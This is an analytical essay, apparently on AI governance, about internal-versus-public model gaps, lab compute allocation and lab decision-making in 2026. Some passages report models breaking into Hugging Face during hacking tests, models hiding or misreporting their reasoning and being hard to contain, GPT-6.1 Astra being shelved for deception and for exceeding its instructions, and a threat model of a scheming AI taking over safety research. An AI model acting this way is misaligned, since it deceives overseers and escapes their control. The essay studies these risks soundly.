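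| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Ignores any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 | Ignores any further speed-up from automation |
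| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra index point | July or December 2027 | The December date relies on staff reports |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that the loop sustains itself |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 | Later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The full model had also failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues were still working out why. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

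Their dates have moved often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Research automation can be ahead of the scenario even when progress on those measures is behind it, but a forecaster who relied on those measures in August would have been surprised by the November comparison on research automation.

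Moving towards earlier dates is reasonable on this evidence, though perhaps by less than the AI Futures Project did. The low end of what METR considered unsurprising was an overall speedup of 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, so it would call for hardly any revision. The case for 2027 is much stronger at 1.9.

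The uncertainty also matters to a government with no view on superintelligence. In the earlier example, the lab was 12 months, at its normal pace, from a model able to disable a power grid. If the government hears two months late and needs six months to protect the grid, it needs eight months in total, so it will finish in time only if AI speeds up the lab's progress by no more than 1.5 times. That is the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Anthropic, so if progress on dangerous abilities has kept up with the benchmarks, the government would probably be too late.

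## How far ahead of public models are the ones used inside?

A government that hears about a model two months late, as in the power-grid example, would be in about the same position as Anthropic's customers were in 2026. From late February to late September, the best model available to most Anthropic staff was ahead of the company's best public model by an average of about two months of progress at Anthropic's current pace, or four months at its pace in 2024 and most of 2025. The gap varied a lot, and staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public could use any model of its class.

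### What staff can do that customers can't

Even after a model goes on sale, customers may get less from it than its makers do. Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that the public could use, has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An employee with an unrestricted version avoids this. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks sent to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Some of those tasks may have been harder, so the weaker model may not explain the whole difference.

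Staff can also spend far more on each task. According to figures that dprkay read from an OpenAI chart (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, roughly twice as much as five weeks earlier. If the chart uses customer prices, the cost to OpenAI might be a tenth of that. Customers could in principle spend as much, but few have a task worth the money. A lab does, since AI researchers are, according to Stix and colleagues, the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. The extra computing power allows many attempts at the same problem, so staff may achieve more even with a model identical to the public one.

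Fewer outsiders check how companies use models internally. METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that internal use could create unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could be dangerous because somebody might steal them. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) still describes the usual practice as assessing a single model when the company releases it. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding misalignment. These would also cover models that staff use between releases.

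OpenAI had an accident of this kind in July 2026, while testing how well its models could hack. It had made the models less likely to refuse, and one was an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety check at the unreleased model's launch would have come too late to prevent this.

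### Two ways internal use could end badly

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., Apollo Research, April 2025) focuses on loss of control and the undetected accumulation of power.

Loss of control begins with a scheming AI, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The company doesn't know this and puts the AI to work on research, perhaps in place of its safety researchers. The work gives the AI access to computers and other resources it can use for its own ends. If it has taken over the safety research, the staff have fewer ways to notice the scheming. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* follows this path almost exactly.

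*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, explains why a check before release may not help. The AI that staff use internally helps to build its successor, so the successor's goals depend on the earlier model's. A check made when the company is ready to sell the successor comes too late to stop harmful goals from being passed on. An AI capable of taking over might also be able to appear safe.

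A lab could accumulate power even if its AIs were aligned. A lab whose AIs do its research can pull further ahead of its rivals, and it may sell less of its best work to protect that lead. Outsiders would then see little of what the lab could do. Stix and colleagues fear that, without anyone noticing, the lab could become powerful enough to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

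An official would have to look for these dangers in different ways. If an AI were scheming, the company's leaders could answer every question honestly and still be wrong, as OpenBrain's leaders are when they reassure the President. Leaders who were accumulating power would know the truth and have a reason to hide it.

The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that a company can lose control of models during internal testing. But OpenAI had given those models hacking tasks, which is very different from an AI secretly pursuing its own goals for months. The accumulation of power is more speculative still, and would be harder while several labs are close to the lead.

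Keeping a model inside does protect against misuse by the public, such as criminals using it to break into a bank. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that a delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but is less sure about the longer term, because people learn what a model can do by using it, and a wider release lets more defenders prepare. Anthropic faced this trade-off with Mythos Preview.

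### Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic had found by March 2026 that Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. The company decided against a general release and created Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since staff began using it |
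|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic deploys the first version internally | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access to it | 6 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use | 15 |
| Late June | Mythos Preview is still not on general sale, and US export controls are holding up Fable | 17 |

A Glasswing partner therefore waited at least six weeks, and an ordinary customer 15. Anthropic's researchers worked with Mythos throughout.

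The government caused some of the later delay. It placed export controls on Fable and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The controls on Fable may also have delayed its use inside Anthropic, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, but they didn't delay its development.

The essayist would have released Mythos soon after training because they don't think it posed a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a strict standard for delaying a release, since even a few weeks' delay could have prevented a lot of less-than-catastrophic damage by giving network owners time to repair the vulnerabilities that Goldstein described. But during the delay, the public and most governments had no direct experience of a model that was already helping to build its successors.

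### The gap in index points

METR's November report on Anthropic provides the best measurement of the release gap. METR plotted the scores of the company's public models alongside its internal ones, some labeled with names such as Model 2 and Model 4. It dated each internal model from when most employees could use it.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to compare internal and public models on each day between the arrival of an early Mythos Preview in late February and the arrival of Model 4 in late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for a period when Fable was rolled back.

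Converting points into months requires an estimate of how fast scores rise. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points would take a little over four months. But Brinton's points are on Anthropic's version of the index, where a point may not be the same size.

Both versions estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, if enough other results connect them. Anthropic added many private benchmarks. A reference page on *Epoch AI* explains that few results connect these to the public data, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, gives the same warning.

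The pace on Anthropic's own scale is safer to use. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. METR found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, so the earlier pace was about 15 points a year.

| Pace used for the conversion | Points a year | Time to gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, best model from any company, since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic's index, March 2024 to October 2025 | About 15 | 3.9 months |
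| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | About 29 | 2.1 months |

The four-month estimate is therefore about right as a measure of ordinary progress, but only because Anthropic's earlier pace on its own scale happens to be close to 14. At its current pace, Anthropic makes the same progress in about half the time. Under METR's confidence interval for the acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8 times, that would be between 1.4 and 2.6 months.

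The gap was sometimes much smaller. On two dates when Anthropic had a new public model, its internal model scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress. dprkay interprets each pair as two versions of the same underlying model.

The average probably understates the gap for the people closest to the research, because METR counts from when most employees had access. A small team could have been using a model for weeks by then. METR also had to rely on what Anthropic showed it because, as Lorica points out, it didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

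The average may overstate the gap for customers, who can also buy from other companies. In June, Fable 5 scored 161 on Epoch's index, 2 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. By that measure, customers without access to Fable could buy a model nearly as good. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fable scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro 58.6%. Labs use their models heavily for coding, so two models with similar general ability can still differ in how much they help with research.

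### What public models reveal

Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that the change is visible on Epoch's ordinary index from public models alone. OpenAI's trend had steepened by a similar amount in 2024, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting a late benefit from a training method that OpenAI had adopted earlier, in which models learn to reason by trial and error.

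Scores from public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models' scores rule this out, and says that adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay is less certain and finds that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, of about 1.6, also fits the full data quite well. Either way, an official with only public scores would have known that something had changed, but would have had a harder time telling whether the faster progress would continue.

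### Why the same delay hides more as research speeds up

A release delay hides more progress when the lab is moving faster. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this to widen the capability gap even if the delay in months stays the same. The calculation multiplies the delay by the speed-up in AI progress as a whole, not in algorithms alone.

| Speed-up | Ordinary progress hidden by a four-month delay | Delay that would hide four months of ordinary progress |
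|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.9 | 7.6 months | About 9 weeks |
| 3 | 12 months | About 6 weeks |
| 10 | 40 months | About 12 days |

An official who tests a public model after a four-month delay is four months behind if progress continues at its ordinary pace. If progress is three times as fast (a speed-up of 3), the same delay leaves the official behind by a year of ordinary progress. If the speed-up rose steadily from 1 to 3 during those four months, it would average 2, and the official would be behind by eight months of ordinary progress.

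Anthropic's average gap in 2026 corresponds to the second row. Customers were about nine weeks behind, but progress was nearly twice as fast as before, so the gap was equivalent to four months of progress at the old pace. A government that had based its plans on the release delays of 2024 could have seen delays halve while public models remained just as far behind in capability.

A fixed reporting deadline has the same weakness. If a company has 60 days to report a new model, the report describes a model that is two months behind the company's latest work at the old pace. If research runs three times as fast, the gap grows to what would have been six months of progress at the old pace. To keep the hidden progress constant, the deadline would have to shorten as research accelerated, and by a speed-up of 10 there would hardly be time to test the model properly.

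### What insiders said in November

METR's data stop in September. Two months later, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. She wrote that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. They sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, which makes monitoring harder.

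Some employees thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would extend the release gap indefinitely.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the unreleased models are much stronger or said how much stronger they are.

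Mills gives no test scores for the models, so readers can't tell how large a lead "far more powerful" means in points or months. Her sources are also anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The companies have published a little about earlier models. AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests* gives a score of 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2 on Anthropic's private Codebench test, but outsiders can't run that test on other models.

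Public results make a large gap plausible, at least in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Some of the difference may come from the computing power that the labs spent on each proof. The results also don't show how far ahead the same models are at hacking or AI research, which would matter more to a defence ministry.

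### Will the need for revenue keep the gap short?

The commercial argument against a long gap is that labs have to sell their best models to pay for the next ones. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That money buys computing power, and a company that stopped improving its products would soon lose customers to its rivals. The scenario in which OpenBrain's rivals are a month behind depends on the same pressure.

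Events in 2026 mostly support this view. Anthropic launched Fable nine weeks after announcing it would restrict Mythos, and its internal models were on average modestly ahead of its public ones. The longest delays came from fears about hacking and government controls, which commercial pressure can't always overcome.

But a lab can earn money without selling its best model. It only needs to offer something better than its competitors do, and it can sell a restricted or cheaper version while its staff use the full one, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. Revenue therefore tends to limit how far a lab's products fall behind its rivals' products, not how far they fall behind its own research. If every lab held back its best model for six months, none would lose customers to the others.

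Patel expects the incentive to release models to weaken as research speeds up. Before a launch, a company has to build safeguards and customer interfaces, deal with legal questions, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from research. Releases could also become unpopular if each new model threatened another group of workers. And a company that expected to reach superintelligence soon might value the profits from getting there first far more than a few extra months of sales.

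Investors would have to share that expectation, because a lab that gave up sales would need their money to keep buying chips. They might accept this for a few months if they had seen the internal model, but a longer wait would be a large bet on a product that nobody could buy. The need for revenue is a good reason to doubt that a lab would hide its best work for years while it still depended on customers. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a delay of a few months, and if progress inside the lab were three times as fast as usual, even a two-month delay would hide half a year of ordinary progress.

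## How do labs divide their compute, and what does the division decide?

A lab can speed up its research without buying more chips by reassigning chips that serve customers. Outsiders know more about how labs divide their computing power than they did a year ago, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public.

A lab has to divide a limited supply of chips among experiments, final training runs, AI agents doing research, safety work and paying customers, including governments. Some of this work has two purposes. For example, a test of whether a model can hack is useful both to the safety team and to engineers who want to sell the model as a security tool. A lab therefore has some choice about what it counts as safety work.

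### Disclosed figures and estimates

The most detailed breakdown, now dated, is Epoch AI's estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. The figures came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

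Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion in R&D money, went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. The 10% is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even at $1.2 billion, most of the $5 billion would have gone to other work.

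The compute forecast behind *AI 2027* may understate how much of OpenAI's compute went to experiments in 2024. Dean gave experiments 4% and training runs 40%, but by Epoch's figures, the final runs of released models took about 7%. The categories don't match exactly, but if experiments already had much more than 4%, there is less room for the ninefold rise in their share that Dean projects by late 2027.

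OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research got a smaller share than in 2024 but more money; Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion.

Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company disclosed them to investors. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the first half of 2026 and puts the same expense at $2.334 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, up 135%. The table treats the rest of the $8.945 billion as R&D.

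| Company and period | R&D compute | Customer compute | R&D share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% | Estimate from investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9bn | About the same | About 50% | Estimate from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | About $1.3bn | About $1.0bn | 56% | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | Estimate from press reports |
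| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About $6.5bn | $2.4bn | 73% | Calculated from disclosed figures |

The full-year estimate for Anthropic is from Epoch AI. The calculated rows could be too high or too low, because the cost of serving customers may include non-computing costs such as support staff and may leave out free users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share of compute used to serve customers at less than a third, which is consistent with these figures.

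Kahn also says Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for R&D alone, but that is more than the company spent on computing in total. R&D World reports $9.74 billion as Anthropic's entire R&D budget, so Kahn's figure probably includes salaries and other costs.

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years. Its spending on computing to serve customers grew only 2.4-fold, while its spending on all other computing grew fivefold. Dean expected the share spent on serving customers to fall in this way, though the forecast was for a single dominant lab and Anthropic has close rivals.

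Neither Epoch's estimates nor the press accounts of the filing show how much compute goes to safety work, AI agents or government customers. dprkay's reading of the OpenAI chart allows a rough guess for agents. If a thousand employees each used $7,500 worth of AI a day, that would come to $2.7 billion a year at customer prices, or about 5% of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026. The true share is probably lower, since $7,500 was the 90th percentile and OpenAI's own costs are below its prices.

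### A lab with 100 units

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 for research, including 3 for safety, and 40 for customers. Its leaders could change this split in many ways, including the two shown here.

| Use | At the start | After moving 20 units from customers to research | After moving 2 units from safety to other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Other research | 57 | 77 | 59 |
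| Customers | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Moving 20 units away from customers raises research compute from 60 to 80, a gain of one third. The country still has the same number of chips, in the same buildings, using about the same electricity. Under Greenblatt's formula, software would improve about 14% faster if the researchers worked at the same pace.

Cutting safety from 3 units of compute to 1 barely affects speed, because other research gains less than 4% more compute. But the safety team loses two thirds of its compute, and customers notice nothing. An official worried about losing control of AI would care more about this cut than about the larger move, which would matter more to someone worried about losing a race. The fictional labs increase safety's share when they become alarmed. In the AI Futures Project scenario with three close rivals, Elaris eventually gives 20%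 of its compute to alignment and control.

On the real figures, a lab could gain only a limited amount of research compute by taking the chips that serve its customers. If customers used 27% of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, giving all of it to research would have raised research compute by 37%. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. At those rates, Anthropic would gain the same 37% from ordinary growth in less than three months. OpenAI, with an even split between research and customers, could double its research compute by cutting off its customers, a gain equal to about eight months of growth. A lab can do this only once, so it would matter most over a short period, such as when its rivals are a month behind.

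### Compute as a national stock

Security analysts usually treat compute as something a country has. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) advises the US government to keep most advanced computing power at home while encouraging other countries to build on American technology. It recommends doing this through export controls, export promotion and support for new data centres.

This approach explains the competition between countries well. A country that can't buy or make chips will struggle to keep up, however cleverly its labs divide the ones they have. Governments can also affect how much compute labs get, by blocking chip shipments or approving power stations. Over several years, growth in a lab's total compute matters far more than how the lab divides it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch, and no change in the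 split could have done as much for its research.

The national total is less useful for judging what a particular lab can do. Epoch AI thinks frontier labs probably use a minority of the world's AI compute, so a lab can grow by renting chips that somebody else was using. SpaceX owns a frontier lab but now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic signed deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029. When Anthropic takes over chips that SpaceX already has running, Anthropic's research can speed up with no change in the national total.

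Outsiders also don't know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The gap between those two figures is larger than Epoch's central estimate for all of Anthropic, 1.2 million.

If final training runs take only a tenth of R&D compute, most of it goes to finding out what works. A rival who learned what works could skip many of the experiments and, as Epoch points out, match the results for a fraction of the cost. Export controls would then give less protection than one would expect from the difference in chips, especially against a country with spies inside the lab.

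CNAS recognises part of the problem. It says people working on AI and national security have paid little attention to how AI companies make money, and lists a company's own internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. It warns that internal use may create dangers that governments find hard to manage, and recommends requiring companies to report the most serious ones. But its example of internal use is a company improving its ad targeting, rather than a lab using AI to build the next model.

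### What limits a lab's freedom to shift compute

Labs commit to buying compute long before they know how much customers will want. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the chips, so it needs sales to cover the payments. In the short run, though, these contracts make it cheaper for a lab to move chips from serving customers to research, because it is already paying for them and gives up only the revenue they would have earned.

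Anthropic's promises to customers are much smaller. In June 2026 it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of undelivered services, less than its revenue for the previous three months. Many customers can leave or cut back with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would make its revenue more reliable but make it harder to reassign the chips that serve those customers.

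A rich lab could bear the lost revenue for a while. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. If it had taken half of the chips serving customers and lost half of its revenue, the remaining $5.8 billion would just have covered the computing bill, with almost nothing left for salaries. Mowshowitz says the company had $131 billion on hand. With no revenue, that would cover computing for a little over three years at the third quarter's rate, or for about 15 months if spending kept quadrupling each year. Customers who left for a rival might not come back.

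OpenAI looks less able to do this. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes accounts, made public by a journalist, that list OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

Investors have less direct power over Anthropic than over most listed companies. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic by vote to put customers ahead of research, but they could sell their shares or refuse to fund the next data centre. Some might welcome more research, since on Mowshowitz's reading the filing's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself.

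The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, own part of it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic has warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first. It has spent years building software that assigns work to different makes of chip across these suppliers, which reduces its dependence on any one of them. The software should also make it easier to move chips between serving customers and doing research. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres that partners will run for it, under five-year leases costing $125.2 billion.

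### Could an outsider detect a shift?

A lab that moved chips away from serving customers might raise its prices, tighten its usage limits or delay a model that takes a lot of compute to run. Labs can also do each of these for ordinary reasons.

| Sign | How a shift to research could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Fewer chips are left for customers | Demand grows faster than supply, or a new model costs more to run |
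| Tighter usage limits | The same | A popular launch, a data centre failure or heavy use by a few customers |
| A delayed release | The lab wants the chips for its own staff | Safety tests, faults or government controls |
| Revenue growing more slowly than compute | New chips go to research | Price cuts, lost customers or capacity bought ahead of demand |

Several signs together would be better evidence than any one of them, but a popular new model could raise prices and tighten limits at the same time. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, while its spending on computing rose by more than 70% to nearly $10 billion. Its revenue for each dollar of computing fell from about $2.10 to about $1.70. A shift to research could explain that fall, but so could weak demand. Mowshowitz also reports that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, that OpenAI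 had a strong competing model, and that some people blame a seasonal dip in demand.

A growing lab can also give research a larger share of its compute without customers noticing. If the lab with 100 units doubles its compute and gives every new chip to research, research rises from 60 units to 160, while customers keep their 40 and their limits don't tighten. If engineers halve the compute needed for each answer, the lab can also move 20 units to research and still serve everyone as before. Prices and limits are therefore most useful for detecting a sudden shift by a lab that is short of chips.

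The size of the newest training run can be misleading too. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch thinks market pressure was a likely reason it didn't use more. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was still rising, but someone who watched only final runs might have concluded that it was cutting back.

Published accounts are more informative but arrive late. A listed American company reports on each quarter several weeks after the quarter ends, so a shift in compute on the first day could stay hidden for about four months. Even then, a single figure for R&D wouldn't show whether safety had lost two of its three units. The cloud companies may learn sooner, since Anthropic told investors that its suppliers could gain insight into its computing needs. But those suppliers also compete with Anthropic and have their own reasons for deciding whom to tell.

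## Could a few people in a lab settle the outcome before a government acts?

People who worry about this usually have three claims in mind: that a few people at a lab make consequential choices, that they could make them without outsiders noticing, and that they could use AI to seize power. Evidence for one claim does little to support the next. OpenAI's executives cancelled a new model in September 2026, which shows that they make consequential choices, but not that they could have kept this one secret or seized power. A small group could also settle the outcome without wanting more power. In *AI 2027*, a committee's 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 leads to disaster, although no member intends it.

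### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's executives have the final say on most releases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a new model needs. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch.

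Fewer rules apply before release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its highest danger level, Critical, even if it never plans to release them. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The framework allows continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not specify who approves this. It covers internal models only in "some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. None of its four risk categories (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) is specifically about OpenAI's own leaders misusing a model.

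Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2024 version, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and had to tell the board before going ahead. GovAI, which researches AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using the first version of Mythos Preview. Much of the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), deals with risk reports and how outsiders review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's process for reviewing models before internal deployment.

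Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers to the board. A trust generally elects most of the directors, and Anthropic (2026) describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. They could in time elect directors who would replace the chief executive, but stopping a training run this way would be slow.

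The companies write these policies and can rewrite them. OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A revision can make the rules stricter, and OpenAI also introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. But a limit is weaker if the people it binds can change it when a model gets close. OpenAI promises to show the board's committee any material change to its legal framework and to publish the change within 30 days of making it, so outsiders may learn about a new rule after it has taken effect.

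### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

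OpenAI gave up a product while competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a close call, and other executives with the same test results might have gone ahead.

Cancelling a launch doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This check would come much earlier than release, but OpenAI was still working on the framework.

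The two leading labs have also made different choices under similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some work on its models because of Astra's hacking abilities, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it need not slow down. If competition alone determined labs' choices, the two would probably have done the same thing.

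By November Anthropic had changed course and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, quoting TechCrunch). Its chief executive writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

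Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors won't always punish a lab for holding back a model.

### What the OpenAI board crisis showed

Formal power to decide isn't always enough. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

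Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, and three of those four directors lost their board seats.

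The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. The staff could leave together because Microsoft had the money and chips to let them continue their work elsewhere. Many also hoped to sell shares soon, so loyalty to Altman may not have been their only motive. Employees can evidently overrule the people formally in charge, but here they did it to restore a chief executive. Staff pressure protects outsiders from a lab's leader only when the staff disagree with the leader.

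In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were a much smaller share of the workforce than the signatories in 2023, since Anthropic alone has recruited thousands of people, and they didn't threaten to resign. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. The letter may have influenced him, but he had other reasons, including his belief that progress was speeding up.

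### How much can they keep to themselves?

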